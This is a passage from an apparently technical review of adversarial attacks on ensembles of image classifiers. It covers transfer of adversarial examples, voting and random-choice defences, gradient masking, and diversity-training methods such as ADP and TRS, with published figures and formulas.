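The copies have close boundaries even though they start from unrelated weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes this to non-robust features in the data. These patterns generalise to new pictures, so training favours networks that use them, and different networks tend to learn the same ones. An attack that reverses such a pattern then fools every network that relies on it in the same way.

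The paper tests this by altering images slightly so that a source network mislabels them, for example calling a cat a dog, and then training new networks on the altered images with those wrong labels. A person would see only cats labelled as dogs, so anything the new networks learned about real dogs had to come from the faint patterns. Architectures that did better on ordinary test images after this training were also fooled more often by attacks made against the source network. The paper compared different architectures, but copies that share both an architecture and training photographs should be even more likely to learn the same patterns.

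*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns belong to the data alone. It reports that non-robust features useful to networks trained on labels are of little use to networks trained by other methods, such as learning to match different views of one image. It also reports that attacks transfer poorly between these methods. This may matter when choosing dissimilar members for an ensemble, but it doesn't help copies that differ only in seed, because they are all trained by the same method.

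Networks that share a feature don't always make the same error. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) sorted transferred attacks by whether the target network gave the same wrong label as the source, a different wrong label or the right one. They tested clothing pictures as well as photographs, and found that when an attack fooled both networks, the labels mostly matched but differed in a sizeable minority of cases.

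Waseda and colleagues attribute the mismatches to networks using the same non-robust feature differently. For instance, a faint texture might be common in pictures of both dogs and horses, and one network might use it as evidence for "dog" while another uses it as evidence for "horse". Adding that texture to a picture of a cat would then cause the two networks to make different errors. When errors are split this way, the correct class can still win a plurality vote if enough members predict "cat", and a system that can abstain can use the disagreement as a warning. But matching errors are more common, and they are the ones that defeat a vote. A training method called DVERGE tries to make members rely on different non-robust features.

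### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training makes each network harder to fool, but Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that attacks made on one adversarially trained network are unusually good at fooling others. This is a reason to doubt that a vote among such networks would be safer still. The researchers prepared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 36 ImageNet architectures, made attacks on eight of these networks and tested the attacks on sixteen others. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked images, so a lower figure means the attacks transferred better.

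| Source of the attack | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Comparisons down a column are the fairest, because the targets stay the same. The accuracy of adversarially trained targets fell from 48.09 to 13.16 per cent when adversarially trained sources replaced ordinary ones. Comparisons across a row are less reliable, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images too, and the figures include those errors. The budget was again 16 steps, the setting that Wang and colleagues consider misleading.

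Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with four adversarially trained architectures and a budget of 4 steps. Attacks on one network fooled another on 5.8 per cent of images on average, and on 13.6 per cent for the worst pair. These rates look low partly because the targets also resist direct attacks, which succeeded on only 14 to 42 per cent of images. Wang and colleagues therefore divide each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target. This ratio averages about 18 per cent over all pairs. The ratio for PGD attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50 is about 3 per cent, assuming direct attacks on the other ordinary networks succeed nearly every time, as they did on the ResNet-50.

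Adversarially trained networks thus have fewer weaknesses but share more of them. The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", overstates the danger for classifiers at this budget, since an attack on one network left the others right about 94 per cent of the time. A vote among such networks may still be robust, but that would come mostly from each network's own resistance to attack rather than from differences between them.

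Whether an attack transfers seems to depend more on the training method than on the architecture. PGD attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 0.4 per cent of images, and attacks on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues also mapped which pixels each network was most sensitive to. The maps of ordinary networks looked like noise and had almost nothing in common, while those of adversarially trained networks concentrated on the object and partly overlapped. If adversarial training removes a network's reliance on faint patterns, an attacker has to alter the visible features that all the networks use.

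*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that perturbations that look meaningless are related to meaningful features, and uses this link to make targeted attacks that transfer very effectively to other networks.

### What theorems about voting assume

Hsu and colleagues prove that a majority vote can resist an attack that fools some of its members. They study the Rashomon set, the set of all models of a given kind whose training objective is within a small tolerance of the best. Copies trained from different seeds can be thought of as a few draws from such a set.

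Their first theorem on voting concerns an odd number k of models and a fixed rule that assigns a perturbation to each input. It assumes that the perturbation fools each model with probability at most p, where p is below one half, and that the models fail independently. Then

P(at least half the models are wrong) ≤ (2√(p(1 − p)))ᵏ

If p is 20 per cent, the bound is 0.8ᵏ, which is 8.6 per cent for eleven models and less than one in a billion for 101.

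A second theorem replaces independence with a limit ρ on the correlation between any two models' failures. As the ensemble grows, the bound approaches

p(1 − p)ρ / (p(1 − p)ρ + (½ − p)²)

With p at 20 per cent and ρ at 0.1, the vote fails on at most 15 per cent of inputs, however many members it has. With ρ at 0.5, the bound rises to 47 per cent. This is weaker than the 40 per cent limit that holds at any correlation, because a vote can never fail more than twice as often as its average member. The bound for a large ensemble beats a single member's 20 per cent only when ρ is below about 0.14. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' copies had an error correlation of 0.57 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The correlation under attack could be different, but shared features and nearby boundaries give little reason to expect it to be close to zero. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the assumption that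 p is below one half is also doubtful, because attacks worked almost as well on other networks as on the networks they were built on.

Hsu and colleagues give experimental support for a different defence, in which the owner replaces a model after discovering an attack on it. They trained small decision trees on six tables of data, such as credit records, and attacked the best tree for each. Trees whose ordinary predictions differed more from the best tree's tended to do better on the attacked inputs, with a rank correlation above 0.7 for four of the six tables. Each Rashomon set held roughly 100,000 to 1.5 million trees, so the owner could pick one very unlike the attacked tree. Training a second network from a new seed produces only one replacement, so the owner can't select for difference in this way.

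More seriously, both theorems analyse the vote for a perturbation fixed in advance. That may suit an attack on one outside model, because the attacker chooses the perturbation without regard to how the ensemble's members will respond. The members could then fail more or less independently, if they share few weaknesses with that model and with one another. But an attacker who targets the vote itself looks for the perturbation that makes the most members fail together.

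Suppose that each of eleven members has a 20 per cent chance of being fooled by any given perturbation, independently of the other members. A perturbation chosen in advance then defeats the vote about 1.2 per cent of the time. If the attacker can try 100 unrelated perturbations on the same image, the chance that at least one defeats the vote is 69 per cent, and with 500 tries it is 99.7 per cent. The vote then fails on nearly every image, even though the members are independent for each perturbation, as the first theorem requires. An attacker who knows the members' weights can do better than random tries by using the gradients to find changes that will hurt several members at once.

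## What an attacker who targets the whole ensemble can do

An attacker who knows every member can search for one input on which most of them fail, instead of attacking a single member and hoping that the others fail too. Suppose there are two labels and k wrong members are enough to defeat the vote. The vote then fails on an image x with correct label y if

(largest number of members with fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y, over all changes δ of size at most ε) ≥ k

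Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, analyse each image by the combinations of members that a single change within the budget can fool. For three members A, B and C, the combinations for one photograph might be {A}, {B} and {C}. An attacker can fool any one member there, but not a majority vote. If the combinations for another photograph also include {A, B}, the attacker can defeat the vote, even if very few of the allowed changes fool both A and B. Low error correlation on natural inputs is weak evidence about which combinations an attacker can fool, so it can't show that a vote is safe from attack.

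### How far a linear ensemble pushes the attacker

Linear members show how much an ensemble can gain. Suppose each of m members has a gradient of length 1 and gives the photograph a score of g, so every member's boundary is at l2 distance g from the photograph. Let c be the cosine of the angle between any two members' gradients, so c is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

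Under averaging, the ensemble's gradient is the mean of the members' gradients, and its squared length is (1 + (m − 1)c)/m. The distance to the boundary is the score divided by the gradient's length:

distance under averaging = g √(m / (1 + (m − 1)c))

If a vote fails when k members do, the attacker can choose any k members and move against the sum of their gradients. This lowers all k scores equally, and the distance is

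distance under voting = g √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

The table gives these distances as multiples of g.

| Cosine c | Averaging, 3 members | Majority vote, 3 members | Averaging, 11 members | Majority vote, 11 members | Limit for very many members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 3.32 | 2.45 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 1.35 | 2.35 | 2.00 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.41 |

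The limit is g/√c, so even modest similarity between gradients soon means that extra members add almost no protection. The earlier example of three linear members with unrelated signs is the same calculation in the l-infinity norm. The ensemble doubled the change an attacker needed, but the attack still succeeded because the budget was three times what a single member required.

Averaging does better than voting in this table only because all the members' scores are on the same scale. If one of three members has scores ten times as large as the others', with its boundary no further away, the distance under averaging at c = 0 drops from 1.73g to 1.19g, while the distance under voting stays at 1.41g. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that an ensemble that averages scores can be less robust than its least robust member.

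Negative cosines between gradients would help the defence much more. Three gradients of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have a cosine of −0.5 and add up to zero, so no change to the input alters the average score. But a linear ensemble with this property gives every input the same score, so it can't classify anything.

Accurate members must therefore share part of their gradient. Suppose a photograph of a cat and one of a dog are a distance d apart, and every linear member labels both correctly with a margin of g. Each member's score must fall by 2g between the two photographs, so every gradient has a component of at least 2g/d in that direction. If the gradients are otherwise unrelated, c is at least (2g/d)². At that minimum, the limit g/√c equals d/2, half the distance between the photographs.

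For real photographs, with g = 0.11 and d = 16.6, this minimum is only about 0.0002. Accurate networks could therefore in principle share almost nothing, and how much they do share has to be measured. Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, expect independently trained networks to have gradients roughly at right angles. But *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* found that networks with such gradients can still have boundaries that line up closely, so the angle between gradients at the photograph probably understates the similarity that matters.

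Adam and Speciel measure the share of directions in which a small step lowers every member's confidence in the correct label. This share is one half for a single network and about 1 in 2ᵐ for m networks with gradients at right angles, or 1 in 2,048 for eleven. An attacker who has the gradients can calculate a suitable direction at once, but a share that small would seriously hinder one who chose directions at random. Adam and Speciel also warn against using this measure to compare ensembles. Three identical copies of an adversarially trained network have a share of one half, against about one eighth for three separately trained ordinary networks, but the identical copies may well be harder to attack.

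Multiplying a very small distance to failure achieves little. *Adversarial Example Defenses* found that an average l2 change of 0.11 was enough to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network, while a common test budget is 128/255, or about 0.50. Even if its members' gradients were at right angles, an ensemble would need 21 linear members to push the boundary beyond that budget by averaging, and 41 by majority vote. If the cosine between the gradients were above about 0.05, no number of members would be enough.

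### What diversity means under attack

Even for linear members, the angles between gradients don't determine how much an ensemble gains. In *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) extended Krogh and Vedelsby's result on squared error to attacked inputs. They define diversity as the gap between the members' average loss when an attacker targets each one separately and the averaged ensemble's loss when an attacker targets it as a whole.

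To calculate the gap, they use a first-order approximation, which treats each member as linear throughout the attacker's ball. The worst attack on member j then increases its error from |fⱼ − y| to |fⱼ − y| + ε‖∇fⱼ‖, where fⱼ is its output and ∇fⱼ its gradient at the unaltered input. Squaring this and comparing it with the same expression for the ensemble's average output f̄ gives

ensemble's adversarial loss = average of members' adversarial losses − prediction diversity − gradient diversity − cross diversity

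with

prediction diversity = average of (fⱼ − f̄)²

gradient diversity = ε² × average of (‖∇fⱼ‖² − ‖∇f̄‖²)

cross diversity = 2ε × average of (‖∇fⱼ‖ · |fⱼ − y| − ‖∇f̄‖ · |f̄ − y|)

The bars around a gradient denote its ordinary length if the budget is in the l2 norm, and the sum of the absolute values of its entries if the budget is in the l-infinity norm. With no attack, ε is zero and only prediction diversity is left, which is Krogh and Vedelsby's ambiguity. The other two terms matter more as the budget grows. Guo and colleagues derive a similar formula for cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers use in training, but it contains only the gradient and cross diversity terms.

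They also construct two ensembles that have the same cosine between gradients but different losses. The input is (1, 0), the correct output is 1 and the l2 budget is 2. The first ensemble averages x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − 3x₂. The second averages 1.23x₁ + 1.99x₂ and 1.23x₁ − 1.99x₂, with coefficients rounded. In both, the cosine is about −0.45. Applying the formula gives these values:

| Quantity | First ensemble | Second ensemble |
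|---|---|---|
| Average of members' adversarial losses | 24 | 24 |
| Prediction diversity | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient diversity | 16 | 15.8 |
| Cross diversity | 0 | 1.0 |
| Ensemble's adversarial loss | 8 | 7.2 |

The second ensemble has slightly less gradient diversity but a lower loss, because its cross diversity more than compensates. Training methods that only spread out the angles between gradients can therefore miss part of what determines the loss.

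Guo and colleagues also independently trained up to twelve small networks on two of the CIFAR-10 classes. As they added members, the ensemble's adversarial loss kept falling, although the average cosine and the members' own losses hardly changed. This matches the linear formula, in which the distance to failure grows with m when c stays fixed. But as with unaltered inputs, a lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct labels.

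Calculating the gap exactly is NP-hard, even for two networks. A method that always did it in a reasonable time would also solve a huge family of other problems for which no such method is known. The proof starts from a logic puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Guo and colleagues turn the puzzle into two networks, in which pushing an input up stands for "true" and pushing it down stands for "false". An attacker can raise each network's loss to a certain level only by solving the puzzle, while no attack raises the loss of the two networks' average, so calculating the gap means solving the puzzle. The result concerns specially built networks, and trained ones may be easier to analyse.

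The first-order approximation avoids this difficulty but uses only the slope at the unaltered input. If a network is nearly flat there and drops steeply a short distance away, the formula greatly overestimates its robustness. Guo and colleagues considered adding curvature to the approximation, but the solution then depends on the roots of high-degree polynomials and has no simple formula.

### Combining defences that fail alone

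*Adversarial Example Defenses* tested three combined defences against an attacker who knew exactly how each one worked. The first was Abbasi and Gagné's ensemble of specialists. The second, feature squeezing, runs a network on the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. The third combined three separately designed detectors of adversarial examples and raised an alarm if any of them did. The table gives the average l2 change the attacks needed.

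| Combined defence | Data | Point of comparison | Change needed for comparison | Change needed for combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists and generalist | MNIST | One ordinary network | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | Reducing colours alone | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | Reducing colours alone | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | No detectors | 0.11 | 0.18 |

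The specialists made the attacker's task harder, but the attack in the paper still produced an adversarial example for every image tested. In each case the generalist and all the relevant specialists agreed on the wrong label, so the ensemble had the highest possible confidence in its answer. On CIFAR-10, the full feature-squeezing system was easier to evade than its stronger component alone.

The detectors show how premise 3 can hold while premise 4 fails. Adversarial examples made to evade one of the detectors evaded the other two only 21 and 18 per cent of the time. Yet an attack aimed at all three needed a change of only 0.18, which is too small to see. That is 60 per cent more than the change needed without detectors. The gain is similar to those in the linear example, but the original distance was very small. None of these systems consists of copies that differ only in seed, so the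 results don't show how much a new seed helps.

### Choosing a member at random

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proposed choosing one network at random for each picture and returning its label, instead of taking a vote. The attacker may know every weight and the probability of each choice, but not which network will be chosen. If there are two equally likely networks and no change fools both, the attacker succeeds at most half the time. The system also runs only one network per picture, whereas a vote runs all of them.

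Pinot and colleagues trained the first network adversarially and the second on adversarial examples made against the first. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) re-tested this method on several architectures. For a pair of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the original test gave a robust accuracy of 61.1 per cent, against 45.7 per cent for a single adversarially trained network. An attack designed for random choice between networks reduced the pair's robust accuracy to 40.7 per cent.

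The original test followed the gradient of the members' average loss, which can be zero even when a damaging change exists. Suppose two linear members have opposite gradients, each boundary is a distance g from the input, and the budget is 2g. Moving far enough in either direction fools one member and halves the system's expected accuracy. But the two gradients cancel at the starting point, so the attack never moves and the system appears perfectly robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack considers the members one at a time and rejects any step that would raise the expected accuracy. They prove that it finds a damaging change whenever one exists, provided the members are linear and all label the input correctly at the start.

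Under direct attack, the second ResNet-20 had a robust accuracy of zero, so the system would have done best by always choosing the first. The 5-point gap between the pair and the single network overstates the harm from adding the second network, because the two were measured under different attacks. Under the new attack, the first network alone scored 42.4 per cent, less than 2 points above the pair.

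Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks trained by another method to have different weaknesses. Each classified about 87 per cent of images correctly when the attack targeted one of the others, so premise 3 appeared to hold. But choosing among the three at random gave a robust accuracy of only 14.9 per cent at a budget of 8/255, which means that on average about 2.6 of the three networks misclassified the same altered image.

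Random choice can still help under the right conditions. In their later paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag consider two members with adversarial error rates η₁ and η₂, where the adversarial error rate is one minus robust accuracy. Let s be the share of images on which an attacker can fool either member but not both at once. Random choice beats the better member exactly when

s > |η₁ − η₂|

The best policy is then to choose each member half the time, which gives an error rate of (η₁ + η₂ − s)/2. If the two error rates are 50 and 60 per cent and s is 20 per cent, the system's error rate is 45 per cent. In Pinot and colleagues' design, the second member's error rate is 100 per cent. If the first member's were 54 per cent, s would have to exceed 46 per cent for the mixture to do better than the first member alone, so the two members could share hardly any weaknesses.

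The same paper gives the most direct evidence here on copies that differ only in their starting weights. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained four or five copies of each of three architectures, chose among them at random, and attacked the whole system with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Network | Copies | CIFAR-10, one network | CIFAR-10, random choice | CIFAR-100, one network | CIFAR-100, random choice |
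|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 17.69% | 19.65% |
| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 23.45% | 25.74% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 24.15% | 26.73% |

The gains of 2 to 4 points in robust accuracy come with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images, but they are small compared with what independent weaknesses could provide. The paper proves that if the members' error rates are η₁ to ηₘ, from lowest to highest, choosing a member at random can't give an error rate below the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on. For five equally robust ResNet-20 copies, that limit would allow a robust accuracy of up to 88 per cent. The actual figure is 45.77 per cent, which suggests that on most images where an attacker can fool one copy, the same change can fool most of the others.

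A majority vote among the same copies could do better or worse than random choice. If an attacker can fool two of five copies on an image, random choice is wrong 40 per cent of the time and a majority vote is always right. If the attacker can fool four, random choice is right 20 per cent of the time and the vote is always wrong. Random choice also protects less against an attacker who can try again, because a change that fools half the copies has a 97 per cent chance of working at least once in five attempts.

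### When a test hides the weakness

The cancelled gradients in the two-member example are a case of gradient masking. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) say in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that a defence masks its gradients when the local gradient doesn't usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. An attack that follows the gradient then fails, even though a change within the budget would succeed.

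Ensembles are prone to this problem because counting votes produces no useful gradient, choosing members at random makes the gradient noisy, and members' gradients can cancel out when they differ. Differences between gradients also push the true boundary further away, as in the linear example, so they can make an ensemble both more robust and harder to test. A high score under a standard attack could come from either effect.

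Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built an extreme example to show how misleading a standard test can be. They placed a small image-cleaning network in front of a finished classifier and trained only that network, very gently, for at most one pass through the data. They then combined three such models into a system that chose one at random each time it ran. On CIFAR-10, one version built on adversarially trained classifiers had 90.8 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used package of automatic attacks, but only 18.2 per cent under an adaptive attack. Versions built on ordinary classifiers had almost no accuracy under adaptive attack.

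The front part defeated attacks that follow gradients, even though each of its steps had a well-defined gradient. Attacks that use only the model's output scores could partly avoid this problem, but random choice made those scores unreliable. Each trick therefore made up for the other's weakness against the standard package, but the two together did not protect against an attacker who knew about both. Boytsov and colleagues note that AutoAttack warns users when it detects a randomised defence, but that the warning is easy to miss.

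"Ensemble everything everywhere", a serious proposal by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, has the same problem. A single network receives noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions, and classifiers attached to different layers each score the labels. The system subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each label's highest remaining score across the layers. For each label, it then uses the third-highest score across the layers, so one layer with an extreme score can't decide the answer alone.

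Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its published code and tested it on 100 images from each dataset, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They then made the attack stronger in stages.

| Test | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack made against a plain average of the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
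| Same attack, also averaging over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same attack, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The fourth row shows that much of the apparent robustness came from the way the system combined its layers. Adversarial examples made against a simpler version with plain averaging fooled the full system more often than examples made against it directly. The full system's more complicated combining rule had made adversarial examples harder to find but had not removed them.

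A simple check would have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example within reach, then ran the original evaluation's attack. The attack found one only 60 per cent of the time, so its failures against the real defence were weak evidence of robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also pointed out that attacks on their system produced changes resembling the target class, as attacks on robust networks often do, but Zhang and colleagues found that this resemblance did not guarantee robustness.

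Mistakes in an attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. The first version of the re-evaluation had a bug that let the changes grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

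## Training the members of an ensemble to differ

Ensemble members that differ only in their random seed have mostly the same weaknesses. Several groups have changed training to reward differences between members, while keeping the same architecture and data for all of them. Some tried to make the members' scores differ, and others their gradients or the features that attacks exploit. The most successful of these methods make an attack on one member almost harmless to the others, as premise 3 requires, but they protect much less against an attacker who targets the whole ensemble.

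The CIFAR-10 tests of these methods set the perturbation budget in the l-infinity norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The usual budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Many published results use 0.01, less than a third of that.

### Spreading out the wrong labels

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). It trains members to differ in the scores they give to wrong labels, since those are the labels an attack can produce. They reasoned that if the most likely wrong label differs from member to member, an attack on one member should transfer less often to the others. They did not reward differences in the score for the correct label, because that would make accurate networks worse.

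One measure of an ensemble's diversity on a training image uses each member's scores for the wrong labels, scaled into a vector of length 1. The diversity is the squared volume of the slanted box that has these vectors as its edges. For two members this is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Suppose two members each score a photograph of a cat 0.7 for "cat". If both give "dog" 0.2 and "fox" 0.1, the vectors coincide and the diversity is 0. If one member instead gives "dog" 0.1 and "fox" 0.2, the cosine is 0.8 and the diversity is 0.36. If one gives the whole 0.3 to "dog" and the other gives it to "fox", the diversity is 1.

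The training loss is

loss = sum of the members' own losses − α · H − β · log(diversity)

where α and β are weights. H is the entropy of the averaged scores, which is larger when they are spread more evenly over the labels. Pang and colleagues prove that the diversity term does nothing in the ideal solution without the entropy term. Diversity depends only on the proportions of the wrong-label scores, so the members can still minimise the loss by giving the correct label a score of 1 and every other label zero. With both terms, three members and ten labels, the ideal solution divides the nine wrong labels into three groups and gives each member one group. At α = 2, the value in the main experiments, the paper's equations put the correct label's score at about 0.59. Each member then gives about 0.14 to each of its own three wrong labels and nothing to the other six. The grouping can change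 from image to image, which is why the method is called adaptive.

In each training step, the procedure runs all the members on the same batch, computes the joint loss and updates every member. For ensembles of five and of twenty networks, this took roughly 10 per cent longer than ordinary training. In an ensemble of three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, the members' error rates rose from about 8.5 to 9.5 per cent, but the ensemble's fell from 6.78 to 6.56 per cent.

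Pang and colleagues reported that the ADP ensemble was 48.4 per cent accurate under projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.01, compared with 23.4 per cent for an ordinary ensemble. An ensemble trained with only the entropy term reached 43.2 per cent, so most of the gain did not need the diversity term. They point out that the entropy term by itself also made the wrong-label scores much more diverse, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of diversity from that of lower confidence.

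Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested ADP and twelve other defences from leading conferences, and got past all thirteen. Two of the ADP results looked odd to them. The ensemble had apparently beaten an adversarially trained one at a budget of 0.02 (31.0 against 27.8 per cent under one attack). An attack had also done more damage when it started from the original image than when it started from a random point, although random starts usually help.

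Both details suggested that the attacks had stopped too early. The attacks in the original test took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so an attack that began at the photograph could change a pixel value by the full budget only if all ten steps pushed it in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues started with the published networks and attack code and strengthened the attack in stages, keeping the budget at 0.01.

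| Attack on the ADP ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Boundary attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Boundary attack, repeated a few times | 0% |

The boundary attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already mislabels and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image, so it doesn't depend on the gradient near the original. Ordinary attacks, run for long enough, reduced ADP's accuracy to zero at less than a third of the usual perturbation budget, without exploiting anything peculiar to ADP.

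Verma and Swami (2019) separated the members' outputs more drastically, by giving each member a different task. As Tramèr and colleagues describe the design, every label has a codeword, a string of zeros and ones with one digit for each member. A member whose digit is 1 for "dog", "horse" and "ship" and 0 for every other label learns only to tell those two groups apart. The ensemble returns the label whose codeword is closest to the members' outputs.

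Suppose five members use the codewords 00000 for "cat", 11100 for "dog" and 00111 for "frog", any two of which differ in at least three places. If an attack on a photograph of a cat flips only the first member's output, the result is 10000, which is still closest to "cat". If it flips the first two members' outputs, the result is 11000, which is closer to "dog". Like a majority vote, such a code can correct errors by a few members but not by many at once.

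Verma and Swami reported 57 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and nearly 40 per cent at 0.5. The second figure can't be a true robust accuracy, because a change of 0.5 can turn every picture the same plain grey, and a classifier given the same picture every time is right on only about a tenth of a test set with ten equally common labels. Tramèr and colleagues took the figure as a sign of gradient masking. They suspected that the masking came from the program's final steps, which squeezed each output into the range from 0 to 1 and then took logarithms twice. Calculating the outputs this way is very prone to rounding errors.

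Removing the squeezing and one of the logarithms and changing the attack's loss brought accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 below 20 per cent. Aiming the attack at each of the nine wrong labels in turn, from five random starting points, then brought accuracy below 5 per cent.

The same study tested EMPIR, an ensemble whose members differ in numerical precision. One member is an ordinary network, and the other two store their weights and internal signals in two or four bits. EMPIR takes a majority vote, but a standard attack on the average of the three members' scores still reduced its accuracy to 1.5 per cent with perturbations of at most 0.031.

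### Turning the gradients apart

An attacker follows gradients, so a more direct approach is to make the members' gradients point in different directions. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, added a penalty for similar gradients to the ordinary loss:

loss = average of the members' losses + λ · log Σ exp(cos(∇Jₐ, ∇J_b))

Here Jₐ is member a's loss, ∇Jₐ is its gradient with respect to the input, and the sum runs over every pair of members. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine, so the pair with the most similar gradients affects it most. For three members, the logarithm is 2.10 if all the gradients point in the same direction, 1.10 if they are at right angles, and 0.60, its lowest possible value, if they are 120 degrees apart.

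Each training step computes every member's gradient at each training image, compares the gradients of every pair of members, and updates the members to reduce the combined loss. The usual units in these networks have zero slope when their input is negative, which fills the gradients with zeros and stalls the training, so Kariyappa and Qureshi used units that always have some slope. They also added noisy copies of the training images so that the members' gradients would differ near each image as well as at it.

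Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the method only against transfer attacks. Their attacker knew the architecture and the training data, trained a substitute ensemble of five networks and attacked that. For five ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, the most effective of their attacks left an ordinary ensemble with 8.6 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.03 and a diversity-trained one with 50.0 per cent. At 0.09 the figures were 3.2 and 11.7 per cent. Diversity training reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9 to 84.0 per cent. They also counted separate attack directions, using a method from Tramèr and Papernot's group, and found fewer in the diversity-trained ensemble.

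An attacker who knows the members removes nearly all of this benefit. Another group later ran white-box tests on three diversity-trained networks and found that accuracy was 9.3 per cent at a budget of 0.01 and zero at 0.03.

### Why the members must also be smooth

*TRS* (2021) explains why the angle between gradients at the original image gives so little protection. Two decision boundaries can zigzag through the same narrow strip, at right angles to each other almost everywhere, and still almost touch. Any change that takes an image clearly past one boundary then takes it past the other too.

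The angle becomes informative only if the gradient changes slowly. The paper calls a network β-smooth if moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient of its loss by at most βd. A linear function has β = 0, and a large β allows sharp bends. For two networks F and G, the paper proves an upper limit on how often an attack that aims at one chosen wrong label fools both:

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

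The terms ξ_F and ξ_G are the networks' average losses on unaltered images, and ℓ is the lowest loss that either network assigns to the attacker's label before the attack. B is the largest gradient length, S is the largest cosine between the two networks' gradients, and ε is the budget in the l2 norm. The result holds only while the denominator is positive.

Suppose both average losses are 0.1, ℓ is 4, εB is 1 and βε² is 0.5. If the gradients coincide somewhere, so that S is 1, the limit on the transfer rate is 0.2/1.5, or 13 per cent. If they are always at right angles, it is 0.2/1.79, or 11 per cent. But if βε² rises to 2, the limit for gradients at right angles rises to 68 per cent, and a slightly larger value removes the guarantee. In this example, separating the gradients matters much less than keeping the networks smooth. These figures are the theorem's upper limits, and the transfer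 rates of trained networks may be far below them.

The paper also proves a lower limit on transfer. This limit rises as the networks' gradients become more similar, and it becomes tighter as the networks become smoother. Two smooth networks with similar gradients must therefore share adversarial examples. This fits the earlier finding that adversarially trained networks, whose boundaries are flatter, share more of their remaining weaknesses than ordinary networks do.

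The TRS training method, short for "transferability reduced smooth", adds this penalty for each pair of members:

λₐ · |cos(∇F, ∇G)| + λ_b · max (‖∇F(x̂)‖ + ‖∇G(x̂)‖)

The maximum is over points x̂ within a small distance of the training image. For each image, the procedure compares the two gradients, then takes several steps towards the nearby point where the members' losses are steepest, and penalises the steepness there. Short gradients indirectly keep β small. The penalty uses the absolute value of the cosine because a plain cosine would be lowest for opposite gradients, and members with opposite gradients contradict each other.

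The paper compared its method with ADP and diversity training on CIFAR-10, and tested versions of the method with parts of its penalty removed. The table shows accuracy in white-box tests. The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, and the others use projected gradient descent with 50 steps.

| Training method | One step, budget 0.02 | 50 steps, budget 0.01 | 50 steps, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
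| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Diversity training | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| TRS, gradient angles only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRS, steepness penalised only at the image itself | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Full TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

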